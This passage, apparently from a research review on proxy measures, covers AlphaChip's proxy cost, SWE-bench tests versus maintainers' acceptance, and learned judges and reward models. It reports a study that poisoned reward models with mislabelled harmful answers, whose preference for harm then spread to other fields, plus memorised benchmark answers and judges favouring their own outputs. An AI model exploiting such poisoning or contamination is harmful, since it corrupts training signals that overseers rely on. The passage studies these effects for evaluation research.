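In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), the San Diego team repeated its work with most of these objections in mind. The team used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training, used 256 processes to collect experience and added 7-nanometre designs. It still had half as many graphics processors and collecting processes as Google, but argued from Google's papers that this would slow training without making the layouts worse. On Google's one public 7-nanometre design, the team's AlphaChip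 layout had a proxy cost of 0.761, better than the 0.787 in Google's published run, which suggests that the team was running the system properly.

The main comparison covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases. AlphaChip had less total negative slack than simulated annealing in more than half of them. For the two larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip on all the final measures in five of the six cases.

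The table shows the results for BlackParrot, an open-source processor with four cores and 220 macros, in the 45-nanometre process.

| | Simulated annealing | AlphaChip | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 0.878 | 0.970 | 1.263 |
| Final wirelength (metres) | 28.9 | 33.2 | 25.9 |
| Power (milliwatts) | 4,512 | 4,569 | 4,470 |
| Worst slack (picoseconds) | −230 | −230 | −97 |
| Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | −3,013 | −1,487 | −322 |

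Ranking these layouts by proxy cost gave the opposite order to ranking them by total negative slack, a measure of how far a chip misses its timing targets. The expert's layout had the worst proxy cost but the least wire, the lowest power use and the best timing.

The components of the proxy cost help to explain why. AlphaChip's cost was 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970, and the expert's was 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263. The wirelength term correctly favoured the expert, but the expert had packed the blocks more tightly, and the density and congestion terms outweighed the shorter wires. The proxy penalises congestion because too many wires in one place can make a chip impossible to route, but the software routed the expert's layout without breaking any design rules.

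The proxy cost did not always rank layouts this badly. In a 7-nanometre process, simulated annealing again had the lowest proxy cost for BlackParrot, and its total negative slack of 425 nanoseconds was much closer to the expert's 357 than AlphaChip's 1,449 was. But whenever the pre-trained AlphaChip produced a layout, the expert's layout had a worse proxy cost and less total negative slack. One such result could easily be luck, because nine AlphaChip runs on one design, all without pre-training, had total negative slack ranging from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The same result across different designs is less likely to be.

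Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the proxy ranks AlphaChip's layouts. They took 30 layouts of Ariane, all with proxy costs below 1, and calculated Kendall's tau between proxy cost and each final measure. Tau was 0.40 for final wirelength, 0.32 for power, 0.09 for total negative slack and 0.05 for worst slack. The proxy therefore ordered about 70% of pairs of layouts correctly by wirelength but only about 53% by worst slack, compared with 50% for guessing.

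Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this test that the correlations were weak but positive. The new correlations are also weak but positive, and the test covered only one design and only layouts that already scored well. A proxy with these correlations could still be useful for rejecting bad layouts, but a system that minimises proxy cost ends up choosing among layouts that score well, and among those the proxy was almost no help in predicting timing.

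### What remains unsettled

The San Diego results show two separate weaknesses, one in AlphaChip's learning method and one in the proxy cost it minimises. Simulated annealing usually achieved a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip, and for BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre process it did so with about a twenty-fourth of the computing. The experts' layouts had better timing despite worse proxy costs, a problem that would apply to any program that minimises the same proxy.

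Later evidence supports Google on some points. The first San Diego assessment had found that knowing roughly where commercial software would put the cells reduced AlphaChip's final wirelength by up to 10%. Goldie and colleagues removed this information in a test on a TPU block and saw no loss of quality, and the second San Diego assessment also found little difference. Pre-training helped with a design with 532 macros, which AlphaChip failed to learn from scratch but learned when pre-trained, although simulated annealing still achieved a shorter wirelength and a lower proxy cost. On the smaller designs, pre-training saved little time, which conflicts with Google's report of a large saving.

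The dispute is hard to settle mainly because the two sides have tested different chips. Google's strongest evidence comes from TPU blocks that outsiders cannot examine, while the San Diego team used public designs. AlphaChip could do better than human experts on the TPU blocks but worse on the public designs, particularly as Google pre-trained it on TPU blocks. Google says that another of its teams replicated the original results, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published replication by outsiders as of November 2025.

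The human experts in the San Diego study spent less than 12 hours on each design, so their layouts may not be the best a production team could achieve. This makes AlphaChip's losses to them more striking, but it also means the study doesn't measure how far AlphaChip is from the best human work.

### Optimising a prediction of the final result

If wirelength is a poor predictor of timing, a program could instead minimise a prediction of the final timing. Chen and Han built PPAPlace to do this. They produced 5,000 layouts of ten circuits, ran them through approximate routing, and trained a neural network to predict timing, power and area from the positions of the macros and cells. They stopped at approximate routing because, in their earlier test, results from that stage had predicted final timing well and took about a twentieth of the time to produce.

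The network can also estimate how moving each block or cell would change the predicted timing. PPAPlace gives these estimates to DREAMPlace, a fast conventional program, which tries to improve predicted timing along with wirelength and density. It then makes further small adjustments to the macros.

On five circuits that the network had not seen in training, PPAPlace improved worst slack by an average of 22% and total negative slack by 51% over OpenROAD's standard program, while power stayed within 2%. DREAMPlace alone had the shortest estimated wires of the programs tested, but its worst slack was 61% worse than OpenROAD's. Three of the five circuits were related to circuits in the training set. On the other two, both versions of Ariane, PPAPlace improved worst slack by 15% and total negative slack by 38%.

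These results are encouraging, but the prediction is also a proxy. On one circuit, Chen and Han let the program keep adjusting a layout to improve its predicted timing and checked the real timing as it went. Over the first 20 steps, the worst lateness fell from 0.82 to 0.76 times that of OpenROAD's layout. It began to rise after step 22 because the layout had become unlike those in the training data, which is the extremal form of Goodhart's law. When the program was allowed 50 steps, the figure reached only 0.77, partly because the program keeps the layout with the best predicted timing instead of the last one.

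It is unclear how well the network would work on an unfamiliar chip. Its predictions of worst slack had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured values on the five test circuits. But when Chen and Han trained it on nine circuits and tested it on a tenth, Kendall's tau was only 0.07 to 0.28, depending on the circuit. That corresponds to ordering 54% to 64% of pairs correctly.

### The case for keeping wirelength

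Uchendu, Goel and colleagues (2026) defend wirelength as a target in *See it to Place it*. Two of them also worked on the 2021 *Nature* article. Their program, VeoPlace, gives pictures of earlier layouts and their wirelengths to a vision-language model, which can process both images and text. The model suggests where to put up to 256 of the macros, and a conventional program works out the exact positions. With Google's Gemini as the model, VeoPlace reduced wirelength by 0.5% to 4.4% compared with DREAMPlace on all eight large designs tested.

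One argument for scoring layouts by wirelength is partly physical. A longer wire takes more energy to charge and delays the signal more, so shorter wires should tend to reduce power use and signal delay. Another argument is that final measures such as power and timing depend on much besides macro placement, including how later software adds buffers and routes wires, so a program that optimised them might be credited or blamed for other programs' decisions. Many public designs also lack the files needed to calculate timing and power.

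The VeoPlace study also took layouts of four designs through the full chip design process, which few studies of wirelength do. VeoPlace had the shortest final wires on three of the four, the smallest area on all four, and the best or tied for best total negative slack on all four. The timing result is weak evidence, however, because most programs had nearly the same total on three of the designs. On two of these, almost every program had the same total. On the third, the totals differed by only about 0.2%, and every program's layout had exactly 259,747 late pins, which suggests that the timing target was far out of reach. On the remaining design, Ariane with 133 macros, VeoPlace's total negative slack was 15% lower than DREAMPlace's and 24% lower than OpenROAD's. On a version of Ariane with 136 macros, OpenROAD's layout had the second-longest wires but the best worst-case slack.

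The studies also report different results for the same program on the same processor. For the 133-macro Ariane, Uchendu and colleagues found that DREAMPlace's worst lateness was about 10% lower than OpenROAD's. Wang, Geng and colleagues found it 8% higher, and a table in Chen and Han's study gives a figure, credited to ChiPBench, that is 2.9 times OpenROAD's. Differences in software versions and settings probably explain much of this. A placement program's apparent success on the final measures can therefore depend on the rest of the process as well as on the layout, as Uchendu and colleagues argue.

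This is a good reason to test layouts under several settings, but it doesn't justify relying on wirelength alone. A designer could use wirelength to search through thousands of layouts, then take only the best 50 through approximate routing. Chen and Han measured 12 minutes per layout, so routing those 50 would take about ten hours.

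## Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Researchers usually grade AI-written code by proxy, using unit tests, which are short programs that run a piece of code and check for the expected result. A better measure of the real goal is whether a project's maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a shared program, would accept the code.

SWE-bench Verified is a well-known benchmark of 500 tasks graded by unit tests. Each task is based on a reported problem, or issue, that a developer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. An AI agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change, or patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the benchmark then runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the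 issue. The other passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover.

Maintainers look for more than passing tests. scikit-learn's *Contributing*, the guide for a widely used machine-learning library, tells contributors to leave unrelated lines alone, follow the project's coding style and add new tests. For a bug fix, those tests should fail on the old code and pass on the new. Two core developers must approve a change before anyone merges it into the main code. The benchmark's tests cannot detect clumsy style or needless edits.

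### METR's review

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared the tests with maintainers' judgement. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written a patch. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes, as they would in their normal work. Apart from a small side check, they saw only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejections.

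The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated about 85% of the 47 as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so the disagreement was therefore largely about small remaining changes. Like the expert ceiling in medicine, 68% is a more realistic standard than 100%.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%. This makes sense if maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones, because a 34% acceptance rate would then mean that half the patches were good. The test scores needed no adjustment, since all the human patches pass the tests.

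On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers accepted about 23% of attempts before the adjustment and about a third after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

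The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't account for this uncertainty. Across that range, a raw rate of 34% would be adjusted to between 43% and 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches from their own projects, which would make the measured 68% acceptance rate too high and the adjusted rates for AI too low. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest, but pytest had only one reviewer, who may have been strict.

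### Reasons for rejection

For most rejections, the maintainers gave one of three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The tests missed the first two problems, but more thorough tests might catch them. Tests of behaviour were never meant to measure poor quality, such as long-winded code that ignores the project's conventions.

The reasons differed between models. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing patches, against 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of them, because many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed but fell short on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches,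 but its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, which the test scores alone would not have shown.

### The trend and METR's cautions

Adjusted maintainer acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, which would mean the gap was widening. The evidence for this is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, maintainer acceptance rose faster than the test score.

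METR also warns against reading the results as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The reviewers could not run their projects' automated checks, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

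The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks such gaps may not last. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, he argues that AI capabilities double every three to six months, so even a tenfold shortfall soon disappears.

### Tests that accept bad code

Other researchers have found faulty patches by running more tests, without asking maintainers. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. When the auditors ran all the projects' own tests, 68 patches failed. They then generated inputs on which a patch and the original human fix might behave differently, and found suspicious differences in 260 patches.

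A patch can differ from the human fix and still be correct. The auditors examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often a sign that nobody had specified what the program should do in that situation.

Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 60 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests but failed a stricter set, and found that eight were correct. Seven had failed because the stricter tests required details of the official fix that were not in the issue, such as the wording of a message. The eighth had failed because a test was broken.

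### Tests that reject good code

The benchmark's original tests can have the same fault. Developers usually write tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work. In one task from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue. A correct patch that gives the function another name fails immediately. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the original developer fixed three issues at once, so the tests cover all three, but the agent's task description covers only one.

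OpenAI took both examples from an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, mostly tests that demanded unstated details or extra features. This rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with. But the flawed tasks alone make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, more than the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated for the whole benchmark.

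A high score may reflect memory as well as skill, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called edit_only, which the issue did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the option from the project's release notes.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after finding that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests so loose that incomplete fixes could pass.

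Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried to measure how strict tests affect scores. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both thought a reasonable, correct fix could fail the tests. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. The 30 best entries on SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others.

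The researchers then had a language model loosen the tests for the flagged tasks, and 61% of 2,186 previously failed patches passed. Counting these as solved would raise an entry's score by up to 12 points. But some of the newly passing patches are probably wrong. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches also passed.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If the tests were too strict and maintainers would have accepted some of these patches, the true gap is smaller. METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found only one issue for which the tests had rejected valid work. Correcting for this hardly changed the results.

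One in 27 is 3.7%, but a sample this small is compatible with a rate as high as about 18%, and METR did not choose the patches at random. If maintainers would have accepted 18% of all the failed patches, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 13, and the tests would still overstate maintainer acceptance.

METR's low figure and Aggarwal and Hu's high one don't necessarily conflict. Aggarwal and Hu looked only at tasks with suspect tests, and a patch that passes loosened tests may still be too badly written for a maintainer to accept.

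### Models released in 2026

No published study appears to have repeated METR's blind review with models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap has shrunk. The closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells a coding agent. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch that fails any essential condition scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many conditions it meets, including less important ones such as readability.

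One task asks for a new function that prints warnings and requires the whole program to use it. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is the same either way, so the patch would pass an ordinary test. But the patch does not meet the maintainer's conditions, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of that warning.

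In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 34.3%, on the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks. By October, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had reached 54.6% on a revised version. If this figure also covers the 100 hardest tasks, as the scores in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* do, the best score rose by about 20 points in under five months. On the new, harder FrontierCode 2.0, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. One common failure that FrontierCode 2.0 tests for is a patch that fixes a bug in one place but leaves the same bug elsewhere.

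These results suggest that newer models meet maintainers' standards more often, but that even the best fall well short on difficult tasks. They can't show whether the gap has narrowed, because the tasks differ from METR's and Cognition did not publish a separate score for tests alone.

Records from real projects look more favourable. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimates that maintainers merged 84.3% of the changes submitted with Claude, 73.5% with OpenAI's Codex and 43% with Cognition's Devin. These rates are not comparable with METR's, because people choose which jobs to give an agent and can correct its work before and after submitting it. Some changes also go unmerged for reasons other than the quality of the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes involving AI agents and found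 that these reasons included timing and the project's workflow.

A maintainer's acceptance is only a proxy for good code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same projects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged AI changes meant to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant improvement or made performance worse. Of the 28 changes with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests gave maintainers no evidence that the change had worked.

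## Can a learned judge stand in for experts?

Expert grading of the kind METR and the NOHARM benchmark relied on is slow and expensive, and a developer training a model may need far more grades than either collected. Many researchers therefore use a learned judge, a reward model or language model that grades work in place of a human expert. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight language models made 13,760 judgments of medical answers before the study's physicians had finished their reviews.

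If a judge's grades differ from those of experts, a benchmark that relies on the judge may rank models wrongly. A model trained on the judge's grades may also learn preferences that experts don't share.

### How a reward model learns from choices

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single score. They then train it on people's choices between pairs of answers. The formula given earlier for the probability that someone chooses answer A over answer B, 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss −log P, where P is the probability the formula gives to the person's actual choice.

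Suppose a dietitian prefers answer A, but the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5. The formula gives A a probability of 38%, so the loss is −log 0.38, or 0.97. If training changes the scores to 1.5 for A and 1.0 for B, the probability rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47. Training adjusts the two scores in proportion to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the preferred answer. A pair that contradicts the model's scores therefore has a large effect, even if the dietitian made a mistake, while a pair the model already orders correctly with 98% confidence has little.

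The data don't include the dietitian's reasons. If the dietitian chose A because it warned about a food allergy, and A was also longer, the model can reduce its loss by giving higher scores to warnings or to length. To learn which one mattered, it needs pairs in which the longer answer lacks the warning.

The judge's preferences then pass into the system it trains. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the language model's original behaviour. With the most common penalty, based on the KL divergence, the ideal result is

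new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the language model is equally likely to give a brief answer or a detailed one, and the judge scores the detailed one 1 point higher. With β = 1, the trained model would give the detailed answer 73% of the time. With β = 0.25, it would do so 98% of the time. A mild preference in the judge can therefore become a fixed habit in the system, even if experts would have chosen the brief answer.

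### GPT-4 and the specialists

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of learned judges in specialised fields. The researchers wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo answer them all. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each question in their field and explained why. GPT-4, then commonly used as a judge, did the same for both fields.

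GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, when guessing would have given about 50%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field.

The explanations help show why the specialists and GPT-4 disagreed. The specialists looked for errors and possible harm, which GPT-4 often overlooked. One psychologist, for example, objected strongly to an answer that suggested a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations tended to repeat details from the question or the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the specialists wanted answers a client could easily follow. Another psychologist liked a short answer because too much information might cause needless worry in a reader with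 obsessive-compulsive disorder. The specialists and GPT-4 agreed more on tone and on the value of referring the reader to a professional.

Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same choices to people without specialist training, who agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. The researchers suggest that developers had trained GPT-4 mostly on the choices of people like these. If so, the model would have learned its raters' preferences, but the study did not test this. GPT-4 and the lay participants may instead have missed the same errors.

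### Checking written criteria

Experts can make a judge's task easier by listing the criteria for a good answer in advance. The judge then decides only whether an answer meets each criterion. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 legal and financial professionals wrote 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Each criterion has to cover a single point, have a yes-or-no answer and include all the information a grader needs. Weights run from −10 for a severe fault to 10 for something essential. Two experts and three language models then checked answers to 101 of the tasks.

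HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, applies the same approach to 5,000 conversations about health, with criteria written by physicians. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B as a grader on 29,511 of HealthBench's judgments, each also made by two to five physicians. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) had physicians adapt 79 of the conversations to Japanese healthcare, and tried nine versions of commercial and open-weight models as graders.

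The table compares the best judge in each study with the experts.

| Study | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.802 | 0.813 |
| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Hisada and colleagues | Kappa | 0.70 | 0.51 |

In law and finance, the best judges agreed with each expert about as much as the experts agreed with each other. This comparison is fair because it measures the judge against individual experts rather than their average. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse, with a kappa of only 0.535. On HealthBench, Gemma-4-31B agreed with individual physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with one another.

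The Japanese result is harder to interpret than the others, although it looks the most impressive. The researchers compared the judges with final labels, set after a group that included physicians had settled disagreements, but compared the physicians with each other's original labels. A physician would probably also have agreed more with the final labels than with another physician. The researchers also picked the best of nine judges on the same data, which slightly inflates the winner's result.

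### Why criteria help

One of PRBench's criteria penalises an answer for discussing section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. With this criterion, a judge only has to check whether the answer discusses section 355, rather than know enough tax law to recognise the mistake and decide how much it matters compared with the answer's strengths. The expert who wrote and weighted the criterion has already done that. Criteria also help judges notice missing advice, which is easy to overlook in a well-written answer.

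Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had Gemma-4-31B choose between two medical answers without case-specific criteria. They used 576 pairs on which every clinician had given the same verdict, which should have been relatively easy to judge. The model's kappa with the clinicians was 0.583. When it judged only which answer was safer, kappa fell to 0.311, but the clinicians' kappa with one another was also only 0.306. The model therefore agreed with clinicians on safety about as much as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was too low to be reassuring.

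Judges seem to have become better at choosing answers unaided since 2024. Gemma-4-31B chose the same answer as the clinicians 86% of the time when neither called a tie, far more often than GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians or psychologists. Some of the difference must come from the choice of pairs, since Szymanski and colleagues kept the questions on which specialists disagreed.

### Faulty criteria and lenient judges

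A judge can apply a criterion correctly and still give a bad grade if the criterion doesn't suit the setting. In one HealthBench conversation, a Brazilian user describes chest pain, and the criteria reward advice to call a Brazilian emergency number. Hisada and colleagues translated the conversation and criteria into Japanese and had 18 models answer it three times each. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion, but 48 did after physicians changed the number to 119, the correct one in Japan. The score of one unchanged answer by Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

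Some of the original criteria were wrong regardless of country. One criterion deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions, and one set of criteria both rewarded and penalised advice to stop taking a medicine.

In conversations that needed no changes, the judge reversed its verdict on 17.7% of the criteria that the adaptation had reworded. It also reversed 7.3% of its verdicts when both the answer and the criterion were unchanged, so some of the reversals were due to inconsistency. The ranking of the 18 models hardly changed, because many of the errors cancelled out. A developer who only wanted to pick the best model might not have noticed a problem, but a model trained on the individual verdicts could learn to repeat the judge's errors.

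Judges also differ in how generous they are. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had two judges grade the same set of one model's HealthBench answers. Gemma-4-31B gave them 59.9%, while the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B gave them 69.3%. OpenAI's grader had given the same model 53.0%, though on a different set of answers. Gemma-4-31B seemed more lenient than OpenAI's grader on criteria written for a particular case but stricter on general ones, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not make the scores comparable.

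### Legal preferences

Most reward models learn from comparisons of everyday answers, which may not prepare them to judge legal work. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 1,331 pairs of answers to mainly Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote criteria, a program or language model used them to score the answers, and a person checked which answer in each pair was better. The benchmark keeps only pairs where the person agreed with the scores, so it probably leaves out many close calls.

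Claude Opus 4.7, a general language model, was the best judge, picking the better answer 86.9% of the time. The best specially trained reward models did so about 78% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that preferences learned from general comparisons transfer less reliably to law.

The gap between these figures overstates the problem, because the two best reward models were much smaller than the leading language models. Each had about 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model of that size, scored only 75.7%. Reward training may therefore have helped a little at this size.

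Better evidence of unreliable transfer comes from two reward models of similar size in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one built on Meta's Llama and the other on Alibaba's Qwen. The Llama version leads by 83.8% to 77.9% on the general benchmark RewardBench 2, according to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026). But the Qwen version leads by 78.1% to 70.9% on the legal pairs, so a developer who chose by the general benchmark would have picked the model that did worse on law. The legal tasks were mostly in Chinese, however, and the Qwen version may have led because it was better at Chinese rather than at law.

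Training on legal comparisons did not reliably solve the problem. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 39,000 pairs that GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers. A reward model that outputs a single score reached 73.0%, worse than the untrained model, while a version that writes out its judgment reached 79.0%. Showing the untrained model a reference answer worked better than either, at 82.3%, and doing the same for Claude Opus 4.7 raised it to 91.8%.

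Asking the judges to write their own criteria first made little difference to most judges' accuracy, but lowered Kimi K2.5's from 80.7% to 71.8%. The researchers think these criteria tend to be generic, covering qualities like clarity and completeness. This suggests that criteria help mainly by supplying an expert's knowledge, and less by breaking the task into steps.

A judge's quality also affected the answers that users would see. The researchers had the small model Qwen3-4B write four answers to each question in samples from two other legal benchmarks, and had a judge choose one. The average score was 51.0 without a judge, 54.3 when Claude Opus 4.5 chose, and 50.9 when the weakest reward model chose. Ten judges ranked in almost the same order on this test as on the legal pairs, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98. The samples contained only 50 questions from each benchmark, so the small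 differences between neighbouring judges may be due to chance.

### Marking a legal exam

Longer legal documents may be harder to judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) concerns the entrance exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The written exam has 50 multiple-choice questions and a practical paper, for which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik took both parts in 2025, and the official examining committee marked their work.

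All three did reasonably well on the multiple-choice questions, but none passed the practical paper. The researchers also had language models grade the written judgments, and these grades often differed from the committee's. The model graders had looked fairly satisfactory in earlier trials with past exams, so those trials were a poor guide to how the committee would mark the real paper.

One exam with three candidates can't give a reliable rate of disagreement, and the models are now old. But the task differs from PRBench's, and newer models may not remove that difference. A court ruling depends on how its parts fit together, and citing the wrong provision can undermine reasoning that is otherwise sound. This is difficult to express as a list of separate yes-or-no criteria.

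### Judges that favour their own answers

Language models often judge the work of other language models, and sometimes their own. Ansari and colleagues tested whether this affects their judgment. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one.

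A model that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best ones, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave that answer. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher. All eight models did this, including the two Qwen models, whose answers usually ranked near the bottom.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias toward its own answers, at 2.94 positions. The published figures imply that it gave them an average rank of about 1.7, while the other judges gave them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but much of this reflected their quality, since the other judges also ranked them highest. Its bias was 0.97 positions.

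This bias persists when the models' names are hidden. On 200 questions, it averaged 1.24 positions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges may have been responding to familiar features of style, formatting or reasoning. In conversations with simulated patients, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

An answer twice as long as another also ranked about 1.3 positions higher, after controlling for which model wrote it. Longer answers may have contained more useful advice, but the result resembles GPT-4's preference for detailed answers in 2024. Using judges from other companies could remove the advantage a model has when judging its own answers, but it would not correct a preference for length that all the judges share.

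The study shows that judges' rankings of their own answers differ from the other judges' rankings in a consistent direction, but it doesn't show whose rankings are closer to those of experts. The other seven judges could be wrong about an answer that its author ranked correctly, and only the physicians' review can settle this.

### Bad preferences that spread

A reward model that learns bad preferences in one field can apply them in others. Puri and Prakash further trained the two Skywork-Reward-V2 models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. One answer in each pair was sound and the other was plausible but harmful. They deliberately labelled the harmful one as better.

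They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight fields, including law, sports and home safety. Before the extra training, the Llama version never preferred a harmful answer. After training on the financial pairs, it preferred the harmful answer in about 97% of pairs from the other seven fields. After training on the medical pairs, the figure was 86%. On legal questions, it chose the harmful answer 100% of the time after the financial training and 97% after the medical training, although neither set of training pairs came from law.

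To check whether any narrow training would make the judge prefer harmful answers, the researchers trained another copy on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled better. This copy preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs. Narrow training therefore caused some of the damage, but most of it came from the harmful labels.

The models' internal workings suggest how the preference reversed. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, which defines a direction. The answer's score depends on how closely this direction matches a fixed scoring direction. In the original Llama version, sound and harmful answers were about 28 degrees apart. Training on either harmful or polite answers reduced this to about 4 degrees. In the copy trained on polite answers, the sound answers' average lead fell from 37 points to 3, but only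 training on harmful answers left them closer to the scoring direction than the sound answers. The model uses the same scoring direction in every field, which may help explain why the change spread.

A general benchmark would have given little warning. The Llama version's score on RewardBench 2 fell by only about 5 points and was still higher than the unmodified Qwen version's. Its score on the benchmark's safety questions fell further, by 6.6 points after the financial training and 11.0 after the medical training, but stayed above 85%.

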